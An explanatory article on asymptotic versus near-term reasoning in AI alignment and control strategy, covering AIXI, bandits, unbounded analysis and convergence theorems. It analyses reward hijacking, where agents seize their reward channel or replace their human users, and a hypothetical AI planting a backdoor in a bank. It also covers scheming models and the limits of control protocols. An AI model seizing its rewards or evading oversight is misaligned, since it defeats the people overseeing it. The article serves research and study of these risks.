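# Asymptotic and near-term analysis in AI alignment and control strategy

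## What do asymptotic and near-term analyses of AI each study?

Asymptotic analysis and near-term analysis are two ways of reasoning about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be safe. In asymptotic analysis, researchers let some quantity, such as an agent's computing power or the time it has to learn, grow without bound, and work out what happens. In near-term analysis, they ask what the AI systems of a given period will be able to do, how developers and governments are likely to use them, and what could go wrong before the period ends. Both are relevant to deciding how to divide money and research time between alignment (building AI systems that do not try to act against what people intend) and control (preventing catastrophe even if some systems do try). They often favour different divisions, partly because of what a statement about a limit leaves out.

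### Limits and finite-time bounds

An asymptotic result describes what happens as time, data, computing power or capability grows without bound. Most such results concern a method whose error after n steps, e(n), shrinks as n grows. The error tends to zero if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a number of steps N such that e(n) < ε for all n ≥ N. In other words, the error eventually falls below any given tolerance and stays there. The definition sets no upper bound on N, so a method can satisfy it even if it needs more steps than there are atoms in the galaxy to get the error below 0.1. Changing the first million values of e(n) would not affect the limit.

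A finite-time bound limits how large an error or loss can be after a given number of steps. It has the form e(n) ≤ f(n), where f is a formula that can be evaluated for any n. If f(n) = 10/√n, the error is at most 1 after 100 steps and at most 0.1 after 10,000. The same formula shows that 100/ε² steps are enough to guarantee an error no greater than ε, which for ε = 0.01 means a million steps. A finite-time bound that shrinks to zero implies the asymptotic result, which does not by itself imply any particular bound.

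This matters when choosing between methods. For example, suppose method A has an error of exactly 10/√n after n steps, while method B has a constant error of 0.05.

| Steps taken (n) | Error of A | Error of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.05 | B |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | B |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | equal |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | A |

The error curves cross at n = 40,000, where √n = 200. A has the higher error at every step before that and the lower error at every step after. An asymptotic comparison correctly ranks A first, but a person who has to act on the result at step 10,000 doubles the error by choosing A. The right choice depends on when the decision matters and on what counts as loss. If errors add up over the whole run, A's early errors keep its total above B's until about step 160,000.

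Crossings of this kind occur in real algorithms. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, as a clinical trial does when it assigns patients to treatments. Regret is the reward forgone by not choosing the best option every time. A greedy policy always takes the option with the best record so far, and an unlucky start can lock it onto an inferior option permanently. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so any policy whose regret grows more slowly must eventually beat it. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that the trial may end before this happens. The expected loss from locking on is the number of rounds times the gap in success rates times the probability of locking on. With an illustrative gap of 0.1 and probability of 1%, the expected loss is 10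 successes over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million. Policies that keep exploring avoid most of this loss, but they give up some reward to exploration in every trial, even those without an unlucky start.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose crediting each option with some imaginary trials and successes at the start, so that a few early failures do not rule it out. Adding more of this padding makes locking on exponentially less likely, but it also delays dropping bad options. In their numerical experiments, greedy policies with well-chosen padding matched or outperformed leading algorithms. Their theory is itself asymptotic, but in an unusual way, since it holds the number of rounds fixed and lets the amount of padding grow.

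Bandit researchers disagree somewhat about how much to trust asymptotic analysis. *Little Exploration is All You Need* (2023) gives the common view that asymptotic regret bounds can predict practical performance poorly, so finite-time analysis has become the standard requirement. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, agree that finite-time guarantees fitted to the particular problem are the gold standard, but they defend asymptotic analysis as a first step because it has historically been a useful guide to finite-time trade-offs. They add that worst-case guarantees can also mislead. For example, the MOSS algorithm is optimal by the worst-case measure but far from the best finite-time performance on particular problems.

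### Three kinds of limit

Arguments about AI safety send at least three different quantities to infinity, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Unbounded analysis works out how an AI program would behave if it had more computing power than is physically possible. For example, a program that searched every legal line of play from the opening position would play perfect chess. No physical computer could finish the search, but the program still fully defines perfect play. Unbounded analysis often studies idealised agents, which are mathematical models of agents with powers no real system has. The best known is AIXI, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes as an answer to the problem of learning from rewards in any environment, "disregarding computational constraints".

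**Unlimited learning time.** An agent that starts in an unknown environment has to explore it, so it can't be expected to act optimally from the first step. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) therefore proposed two standards for its later behaviour. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it acts optimally in the limit in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if it does so only on average, which allows it to keep taking bad steps forever if they become rare enough. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) write the condition as V* − V^π → 0, where V* is the highest expected future reward that any policy could obtain from the agent's present position, and V^π is what the agent's own policy π obtains from there.

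Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that asymptotic optimality requires only that an agent eventually does as well as it can from its present position, not as well as it could have done from the beginning. An agent that ruins its own prospects early on and then makes the best of what remains can still meet this standard.

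According to *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general learning agents, theorists accept a standard with no deadline because the time an agent needs depends on the environment, so no single finite deadline suits every environment. For example, if an environment pays a reward only after the agent enters a k-digit code, guessing can take up to 10ᵏ attempts, which exceeds any fixed deadline when the code is long enough. Leike and colleagues prove that the probability of their agent falling short of optimal by more than any chosen amount goes to zero, but the rate is unknown. They think concrete rates probably can't be obtained for classes of environments as large as theirs.

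Narrower assumptions can make numerical bounds possible. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, prove finite error bounds for a finite class of deterministic environments. Such a case is easier because each wrong prediction rules out the candidate environment that produced it. If the agent starts with 50 candidates and one is the true environment, it can rule out at most 49. Researchers have applied the same style of reasoning to the training of AI systems. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, hopes to use "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process meets a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity.

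More computing power does not by itself give an agent more experience to learn from. AIXI has all the computing power it could use, but it may still stop exploring, and so stop learning, once it calculates that further exploration is not worth the risk.

**Unlimited capability.** This third limit is usually used to test a design rather than to prove a theorem. The essay *Omni Test* describes a thought experiment in which an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the AI would then do something catastrophic, its designers should treat that as a bug now, however remote such powers seem. The essay compares this to a rocket whose software would crash during a rare alignment of four planets. Engineers would fix the software even if the next alignment were a century away, because the crash exposes a general flaw.

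Suppose that programmers plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. This plan fails the test because it works only if no gain comes faster than a person can react. A design that passes would have the AI itself detect any gain that nobody has approved, and pause. The argument for the test is that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on what an advanced agent can do. That is true, but a design that fails at unlimited power may still be safe in every system built in the next ten years, and the test does not identify the level of capability at which trouble would start. *Omni Test* allows estimates of an agent's actual powers, and physical barriers that rely on those estimates, as a second line of defence.

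### What near-term analysis studies

Near-term analysis is the study of what specific AI systems, developers and governments are likely to do over a limited period. "Near-term" refers only to when the systems exist, so it includes analysis of large harms, such as how an AI company might lose control of its own models within three years. Typical questions are whether the next generation of models could do a research engineer's job, how much checking a company under commercial pressure would pay for, and whether governments would notice a problem in time to act.

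EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, an example of near-term analysis, presents a quantitative model of the race between AI capability and human oversight. The researchers call it a proof of concept and see such a model as one component of an early-warning system. It starts from current best guesses about the state of the world, which researchers can revise in response to evidence about real systems, as they cannot do with a limit. But these guesses go out of date, and so do the conclusions drawn from them, whereas a correct theorem about the limit stays correct, although it may never become relevant.

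In the example of the two methods, near-term analysis means trying to estimate where on the horizontal axis the decision falls and whether the constants really are 10 and 0.05. Neither can be inferred from the fact that A wins in the end.

### Alignment, control and the critical period

Alignment means making AI systems that do not try to act against what people intend. Control means preventing unacceptable outcomes even if AI systems are misaligned and try to cause them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the agenda of a funding programme called the Alignment Project, has two research goals, one for each. The control goal is to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them. The alignment goal is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. For example, if an AI system that writes software for a bank tries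 to plant a hidden way into the bank's accounts and the bank's safeguards stop it, control has succeeded even though alignment has failed.

The distinction between asymptotic and near-term analysis matters most during the critical period, which runs from the arrival of early transformative AI until developers build superintelligence safely, build it unsafely, or postpone it. Early transformative AI means the first systems, at roughly human level, that can dramatically speed up research or the economy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. During the critical period, people would have AI systems that were very useful for research, and would have to decide what to do with them before much stronger systems arrived.

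Control is naturally connected with the start of this period. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* gives UK AISI's current understanding that control methods do not reliably scale past a certain level of capability, because the task becomes too hard for human auditors without further scientific progress. More capable systems would therefore need to be aligned. Still, control corresponds only loosely to the near term, and alignment only loosely to the limit. Much alignment research concerns the models that companies train today, and a limit argument such as the omni test still includes a role for barriers that would hold a hostile system.

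The two sides disagree about where in this sequence most of the danger lies, and so where effort should go. Wentworth, in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, looks past the first transformative systems to superintelligence. His strongest argument is that a company will use early systems to work out how to align later ones, receive slop (work that looks good to its reviewers but is wrong), and believe the problem solved, since nobody can test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking death. The strongest argument in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* is that developers can probably control early transformative systems even if those systems are scheming (deliberately deceiving their developers in pursuit of other goals), because developers can test their safeguards and use the results to improve them. Useful work from those systems might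 then help with the harder problem of aligning later ones. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, hopes that AI labour will speed up the scientific progress that alignment still needs, though he is not sure that his outline of the steps deserves to be called a plan.

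## Why study agents with unlimited computing power, and when do the results carry over?

No computer will ever have unlimited power, so studying agents that do needs some justification. In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, argues that if nobody can explain how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, people are still confused about what kind of work a solution involves. It is sometimes worth working on that confusion with every other difficulty removed. His main example is the history of computer chess.

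### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

In the 1830s, American audiences watched the Turk, a mechanical figure that usually won at chess with no visible human help. Edgar Allan Poe investigated it for the Southern Literary Messenger in 1836 and correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside, but he also thought he could prove that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation, as in Charles Babbage's proposed calculating engine, because each step follows necessarily from the last. In chess, he argued, no particular move has to follow from a given position, and the opponent's free choices would disrupt any fixed sequence of motions.

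*Unbounded analysis* calls Poe's remark amazingly sophisticated for its time, because he had noticed that the possible continuations multiply with every move, which is what makes chess hard for a computer. His conclusion was wrong because a machine can examine every possible next move without knowing which one will be played.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the engineer Claude Shannon described how a program could play chess perfectly. The program lists every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line must end because the rules declare a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards from these endings to the opening position, labelling each position. When White is to move, a position is a win for White if at least one move leads to a win for White, a win for Black if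 every move leads to a win for Black, and a draw otherwise. The same rule with the colours swapped applies when Black is to move.

Shannon also showed why nobody could run this program. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move by Shannon's estimate, though his figures imply about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶. He therefore proposed a program that searches only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. A queen counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1, with small adjustments for mobility and weak pawns. The program picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies as well as possible.

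Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The 47 years after Shannon had brought not only faster machines but several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program stop examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already checked. Yudkowsky accepts that an unbounded solution can leave decades of work to do, but his point is about the 114 years between Poe and Shannon. Poe could not have started writing a chess program because he had no idea what it should compute. Shannon did know, and Yudkowsky thinks the most obvious reason is that Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had meanwhile worked out what computation is.

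Poe's second mistake counts against relying too much on ideal machines, because he expected a real machine to have a property that only an ideal one has. He noticed that the Turk sometimes lost, and his essay took this as further evidence of a human player, since a pure machine "would always win". He thought that once an inventor had found the principle for winning one game, winning them all would be no harder. Shannon called this a non sequitur. Poe's claim is false of any machine that people can build, but nearly true of one with unlimited computing power. The program that lets such a machine play one game perfectly would let it play every game perfectly, although it might only draw against a perfect opponent.

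### Why alignment researchers adopted the method

According to *Unbounded analysis*, nobody knows how to write a program that would be a "nice AI" even on an impossibly large computer, just as nobody in 1836 knew how to write one that would play chess. The essay suggests testing whether theorists understand a problem by asking whether they could start writing code. For example, a philosopher might say that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and represent that goodness with a Greek letter. A programmer could write the code that displays the board and accepts moves, and only then discover that nobody has said how to calculate goodness. Someone who tried to sketch the whole program on a whiteboard, assuming unlimited computing power, would find the gap much sooner.

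Yudkowsky adds that the limit may describe advanced systems better than weak ones. Early chess programs made odd moves that reflected their algorithms, while modern programs mostly make moves that look good. He also argues that current algorithms are often a poor way to demonstrate problems that would appear only in much more advanced AI. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that "current" there refers to the algorithms of a decade ago, and that nobody can now make the claim with confidence.

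The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has used a similar rule to choose research problems. It asks what its researchers still could not solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had plenty of computing power and the AI had very simple goals.

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) compares this research to exploratory engineering, Eric Drexler's name for working out what the laws of physics allow before anyone has the tools to build it. In 1959, for example, Richard Feynman pointed out that physics allows someone to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists fitted the Hebrew Bible into a smaller space. Scientists likewise studied spaceflight before the first satellite, and Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years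 before engineers built them. In safety, the closest precedent is Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on the confinement problem, the problem of stopping a program from leaking the information its users give it. Lampson used theoretical models to identify the problem, and computer security researchers then worked on it.

These precedents support studying very powerful machines more than machines with unlimited computing power, since Feynman and the early rocket scientists deliberately stayed within physical law. Muehlhauser and Hibbard accept this restriction and exclude the original version of AIXI, the best-known unbounded agent, from exploratory engineering because no computer could run it. They rely on finite variants instead.

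### How AIXI works

In Marcus Hutter's definition of AIXI, the agent takes an action at each step and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a program could describe, gives more weight to simpler ones, drops those that predict badly, and acts to maximise the reward it expects. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a formal definition, which in slightly simplified notation has three parts:

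ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

w(ν | h) = 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

V(π, h) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_(k ≥ t) γ_k · E_ξ[r_k | h, π]

AIXI follows the policy π that makes V(π, h) as large as possible.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | The history up to step t: all the agent's past actions and percepts |
| a, e | The next action, and the percept that follows it |
| r_k | The reward in the percept at step k |
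| ν (nu) | A hypothesis about the environment: a program that computes the probability of each percept, or approximates it from below |
| K(ν) | The length in bits of the shortest program for ν, called its Kolmogorov complexity |
| ν(h), ξ(h) | The probability that ν, or the mixture ξ, gave to the percepts in h, given the agent's actions |
| w(ν \| h) | The weight of hypothesis ν after history h |
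| ξ (xi) | The mixture: the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions |
| π | A policy, which gives an action for every possible history |
| γ_k | The weight that the agent places on reward at step k |
| Γ_t | The sum of γ_k from step t onwards, which makes V a weighted average of rewards |
| E_ξ | The expected value if the percepts follow ξ and the actions follow π |

The factor 2^(−K(ν)) favours simpler hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis takes 10 bits to write down and another takes 20. The shorter one starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer. Suppose also that the longer hypothesis predicts every percept with certainty, while the shorter gives each one a probability of one half. Each percept then halves the shorter hypothesis's advantage, so the two have equal weight after ten percepts, and the longer one has more weight from then on.

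AIXI is further from reality than Shannon's exhaustive search. A large enough computer could finish the chess search because the tree of moves is finite, but no computer, however large, could work out AIXI's choices exactly, because no program can calculate K(ν) for every ν. Researchers have built approximations, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention one that plays Pac-Man and other simple games, though they add that some experts doubt that approximating AIXI will lead to human-level AI. They still value AIXI as the first complete formal specification of an agent that acts intelligently across different domains, because it lets researchers prove what such an agent would do.

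### What AIXI revealed

The best-known problem is reward hijacking, in which an agent takes control of the process that produces its rewards. This happens because the reward r_k is just a number in a percept, and V counts it the same way whether a satisfied user sent it or the agent arranged to receive it. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the users would continue to give the agent 0.7 on average. If the agent tries to seize the reward channel, it will receive 1 forever if it succeeds and 0 forever if it fails. The attempt then yields p on average, where p is the probability of success, so the agent makes the attempt whenever p is greater than 0.7.

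Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe two results of this kind from 2011. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several classes of advanced agent would take direct control of their own inputs, much as rats in 1950s experiments stopped eating and instead pressed a lever that stimulated their brains. Daniel Dewey showed that agents like AIXI will generally find and modify whatever produces their rewards. For example, an agent that depends on human users for reward will try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism.

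*Unbounded analysis* treats AIXI as a turning point because it was formally defined. A designer who has described an AI informally can answer any objection by saying that they meant something else. AIXI's definition ruled out that reply, so the discussion could move on to fixing the problems. Dewey proposed agents that treat human preferences as unknown and learn about them from evidence. Bill Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid hijacking if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and, instead of a reward signal, maximises a utility function defined over its own model of the world.

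AIXI also drew attention to the boundary between an agent and its world. In the definition, the world affects the agent only through percepts, the agent affects the world only through actions, and the agent's calculations are not part of the world. A real AI system runs on hardware that can break and that other agents can inspect or alter. AIXI cannot represent this properly, because all its hypotheses are programs and no program can reproduce AIXI. None of its hypotheses therefore includes the agent as part of the world, and none links an anvil falling on the agent's hardware with the end of its calculations. According to *Unbounded analysis*, there is a good unbounded specification for a reward-maximiser behind an impermeable barrier, but nobody has one for an agent that can drop an anvil on its own head.

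AIXI can represent its own death indirectly. The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without producing an output. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no further percepts. They prove that this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. If all ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death. Subtracting 1 from every ordinary reward wouldn't change the agent's behavior in most reinforcement learning theory, but here it makes death the best outcome, so the same agent will seek it.

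They also show that AIXI grows more confident of its survival however dangerous its environment is. For example, one hypothesis might give the agent a 10% chance of dying at every step, while another is identical except that the agent never dies. Each step the agent survives multiplies the first hypothesis's relative weight by 0.9, so if the two start out equal, the first has only about 0.5% of the second's weight after 50 steps. The true risk at the next step is still 10%, but the agent can only learn from histories in which it has survived. It may still give a high probability of death to actions it has not tried.

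### Choosing what to idealise

*Unbounded analysis* distinguishes the assumption of unlimited computing power from "unrealism", which includes assuming that an agent knows its environment perfectly, can simulate all of it, or can think for as long as it likes while nothing around it changes. Each of these simplifications may remove a distraction or the problem itself. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the tiling agents problem.

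The problem is to describe an agent that can build a successor, or rewrite itself, and keep its goals. The agent should approve a successor with similar properties, which should approve another, and so on. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how a cannonball could circle a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. Answering that question is not enough to get a rocket to the Moon, but someone who does not understand how an orbit is possible is not ready to design the rocket.

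Yudkowsky rejects the easy answer of giving the agent enough computing power to simulate its successor exactly and judge the consequences of its actions. An agent can only simulate a successor smaller than itself, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last. Exact simulation also avoids the hard part of the problem, which is how an agent can trust a successor whose exact actions it cannot predict. He recommends turning the objection into a new requirement, which here is that the agent must reason about its successor in general terms and approve it without knowing everything it will do.

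The next version of the problem meets this requirement. The agents are deterministic, live in a world with known rules, and have unlimited time to search for formal proofs that a successor will behave well. This is still extremely unrealistic, but the problem remains difficult. An agent that acts only on what it can prove wants to prove that its successor's proofs are reliable. If the successor uses the same logical system, this amounts to proving that everything the system proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules that out for any consistent system strong enough to describe arithmetic. The agent can prove that a weaker system is reliable and build a successor that uses it, but then each generation can prove less than the last.

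Assuming unlimited computing power is a useful idealisation here because it shows that this obstacle remains even when speed is not a constraint. Yudkowsky concedes that the difficulty may come from using formal logic, and that an agent reasoning with probabilities might not face it. He treats this as a challenge to show how probabilities would help.

He also acknowledges other weaknesses of the method. Researchers cannot run the programs they analyse, so they miss some mistakes that a working program would expose. They may also pack everything confusing into a single term. For example, someone could say that an agent maximises expected reward plus R, where R covers every effect of its actions on its own hardware. If nobody knows how to calculate R, the formula is no more a solution than the Greek letter for the goodness of a chess move. He suggests that a paper that was very easy to write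 may have one of these faults.

### Does a bounded solution require an unbounded one?

The central claim of *Unbounded analysis* is that if nobody can solve a problem with infinite computing power, nobody can solve it with less. This is clearly true for chess. If a program beats every human player on a laptop, it will also do so on an infinitely large computer, which can run the same program. So if no program can beat every human player with unlimited computing power, none can do it on a laptop.

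The argument assumes that the program may ignore the extra power and that the task stays the same when more power is available. In safety problems, one of these assumptions often fails. Suppose a planner has ten possible actions at each step, checks every plan up to a certain length, and carries out the plan with the highest expected reward. Its shortest plan for taking over its reward channel has 30 steps. A computer that checks a billion plans per second can check all the 12-step plans in about 17 minutes, but would need about 30 trillion years for the 30-step plans. The planner serves its users when it is limited to 12 steps, because it finds no plan with a higher expected reward, but it takes over the reward channel when it has unlimited computing power.

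Strictly speaking, this does not contradict Yudkowsky, because the planner with a fixed limit of 12 steps would still be safe on an infinite computer. But alignment researchers usually use "unbounded solution" to mean an AI that makes full use of unlimited computing power and still does what people want. The planner's developers have not solved that problem, and they do not need to for their own system.

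The other assumption fails when an opponent's power also grows. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can read it. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could always work out the private key, so the problem has no solution in that setting. Banks use public-key encryption anyway, because the best known attacks on a well-chosen key take around 2¹²⁸ steps, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps per second. The encryption relies on the eavesdropper's limits, so removing them produces a different and harder problem. Control has the same structure, since it aims to restrain AI systems that may be working against their developers.

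A working program is also an unbounded solution, but people can find the program without first solving the unbounded problem. Engineers trained software to recognise faces although nobody could write down the rule for it. Similarly, developers might build a safe system by experimenting before any theorist could explain what safety requires. They would then have less reason to expect the next system to be safe, because they would not know what made the first one safe.

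The 12-step planner does not give much reassurance about later systems either. Deep Blue beat Kasparov after searching a tiny fraction of Shannon's tree, and a better planner could likewise find the 30-step plan without checking 10³⁰ alternatives. The planner's safety depends on both the quality of its search and the speed of its computer, and researchers may improve the search suddenly. The unbounded analysis is correct about what will go wrong if search keeps improving, but it does not show how much improvement that takes.

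### When the limit misleads

Philosophers of science have studied a related problem in physics, where theorists often treat a large system as if it were infinite. John Norton, in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), distinguishes approximations from idealisations, which people tend to confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of the system under study. An idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the system under study.

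For example, when an object falls from rest through a medium that resists slightly, its speed after t seconds is (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures friction. At first this is very close to gt, so gt is an approximation of the real object's speed. An imaginary object falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, is an idealisation. With g = 9.8 and k = 0.1, the approximation is only 5% too high after one second, but after 30 seconds it gives 294 metres per second when the true speed is about 93.

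One can always get an approximation from an idealisation by keeping the description and dropping the imaginary system. Norton's main point is that an approximation does not always yield an idealisation. A property may approach a limit along a sequence of systems even though no limiting system exists, or the limiting system may exist but have a value of the property that differs from that limit.

He uses three shapes to show this. A sphere of radius r has a ratio of surface area to volume of 3/r, which tends to zero as the sphere grows. But an infinite sphere is impossible, because all its points would have to be infinitely far from the centre, and space has no such points. The second shape is a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, made by lengthening a sphere of radius 1. As the capsule grows longer, its ratio tends to 2. The limiting shape is an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is also 2,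 so the infinite object is a good guide to long finite capsules. The third shape is an ellipsoid, made by stretching the same sphere evenly in one direction. The limiting shape is again an infinite cylinder with a ratio of 2, but the ratio of the ellipsoids tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36.

| Total length | Ratio for capsule | Ratio for ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (sphere) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.56 |
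| 20 | 2.07 | 2.37 |
| 200 | 2.01 | 2.36 |
| Limit of the ratios | 2 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.36 |
| Ratio of the limiting shape | 2 | 2 |

The difference arises because an ellipsoid narrows from the middle to the tips. However long it is, its average radius is π/4 of the radius at the middle. As it gets longer, any fixed stretch near the middle looks more like a cylinder, while the tapering parts move further away. The limit is an infinite cylinder, which has no taper. Someone who studied only the cylinder would be wrong about every long ellipsoid, and the error would not shrink as the ellipsoid got longer.

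Infinite systems can also behave in ways that no finite system does. Norton's example is a row of masses joined by springs. A finite row at rest stays at rest unless something disturbs it, but the equations allow an infinite row to start moving spontaneously, violating conservation of energy. In *Infinite idealizations*, Norton adds that physicists often mistake approximations for infinite idealisations. For example, a reversible process in thermodynamics stands for processes that take a very long but finite time, so nobody has to imagine one that takes forever.

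A statement about "unlimited computing power" can be ambiguous in the same way. It may describe a trend among agents with larger and larger finite computers, or an agent whose computer is infinite. Chess is an example where the two differ. Shannon imagined a game between two players with unlimited intellects. They would look at the pieces, and either one would resign or they would agree to a draw, without making a move. A perfect evaluation has only three values (win, draw and loss), so the smallest winning advantage is as good as an immediate checkmate. A program that cannot search to the end of the game has to give weight to being a queen ahead, however deep it searches, and this stops being true only when the search is complete. Studying the perfect player would therefore show how strong chess programs can become, but would be misleading about how they choose their moves.

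### Four tests for a limit result

These examples suggest four questions to ask before applying a limit result to a real system.

One question is how fast real systems approach the limit, which depends on the property. Perfect chess by exhaustive search would take more than 10⁹⁰ years on Shannon's machine, but programs surpassed the best human player 47 years after his paper. Similarly, an AI system might hijack its rewards long before it came close to an ideal agent. In the earlier illustration, the result depended on whether p was above 0.7, which only evidence about a particular system and its safeguards can settle.

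It is also necessary to examine the finite systems directly, as Norton did with the ellipsoids, to check whether approximations preserve the result. Muehlhauser and Hibbard maintain that the results on reward hijacking do not depend on infinite computation. The reasoning supports them, since any agent that compares plans by predicted reward will prefer a hijacking plan if it finds one and expects it to work. The finding that a change in the reward range can make an agent seek death relies on AIXI's probabilities not adding up to 1, but something similar happens in ordinary programs. If a game deducts one point per step and the player can end it early without penalty, the best policy is to end it as soon as possible. As with AIXI, the reward after the end stays at zero while the other rewards shift. By contrast, AIXI's hypotheses fail to include AIXI itself because AIXI is uncomputable. A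 finite agent could have a hypothesis that describes its own hardware, although it might still reason badly about it.

Limit results give little information about losses along the way, so their usefulness depends on whether errors are reversible. A chess program that loses a game can start another, so its long-run record is a fair measure of its quality. But if an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm at each step, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding such harm for 1,000 steps, and its behaviour after a million steps is of little interest. This objection applies especially to proofs about agents that learn forever.

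Finally, the limit object has to resemble what developers are building in the respects that matter. Norton remarks that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how it stacks, but not how it floats. AIXI is a reasonable stand-in for a program that learns a model of its environment and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward. It is a worse stand-in for a neural network trained with rewards, since training may produce a network that never predicts its own reward. Theorems about the power-seeking of optimal policies have a similar problem. Martin and colleagues warn that the computable agents people eventually build may behave in ways their analysis doesn't capture.

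## What do convergence theorems about learning agents show about safety?

A convergence theorem shows that an agent's behaviour eventually gets arbitrarily close to some standard. One of the most demanding standards is strong asymptotic optimality, introduced in the first section. It requires the gap between V*, the best expected future reward still available to the agent, and V^π, the value of its own policy, to shrink to zero. Here this must happen with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, with rewards between 0 and 1. In a dangerous world, a proof that an agent meets this standard is more a reason for concern than for reassurance.

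### Why the agent can never stop exploring

Suppose an agent has pressed a red button 50 times, received nothing, and never presses it again. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st press. In that environment the agent keeps missing the reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Only another press would reveal whether it is in that environment. The same argument applies after any number of presses, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to press the button infinitely often.

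In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter turn this argument into a "Try Everything" lemma. For any computable policy, any recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow that policy for m steps from that kind of situation infinitely often. The proof needs one assumption, called No Heaven, that no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. Without it, an agent that received nearly the maximum reward forever could stop exploring, since it could not expect much more under any hypothesis. All the asymptotically optimal agents that theorists had found explore this way even where the assumption fails.

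As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying very unlikely.

A Bayesian agent, which weighs its hypotheses by probability, may decide to stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe one that chooses at each step between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1/2, and a doubtful action, which gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the doubtful action will always give 0, and discounts future rewards by 10% per step. At the first step, the doubtful action is worth trying because doing so has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. If a trial at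 step 100 fails, the probability that the doubtful action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying. If the doubtful action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will receive only half the available reward from then on. It therefore fails by the asymptotic standard, and AIXI fails for the same kind of reason. But stopping is sensible if some trials could be fatal.

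### Destroyed or incapacitated

The main theorem follows from the lemma. Call an event accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a computable policy would cause the event within a fixed number of steps with probability at least ε. If the environment satisfies No Heaven, then for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point where it is no longer accessible. The reason is that the agent runs the relevant policy infinitely often, and each run multiplies the chance that the event has not yet happened by at most 1 − ε. If ε is 1%, that chance is at most about 0.7% after 500 runs, and it tends to zero.

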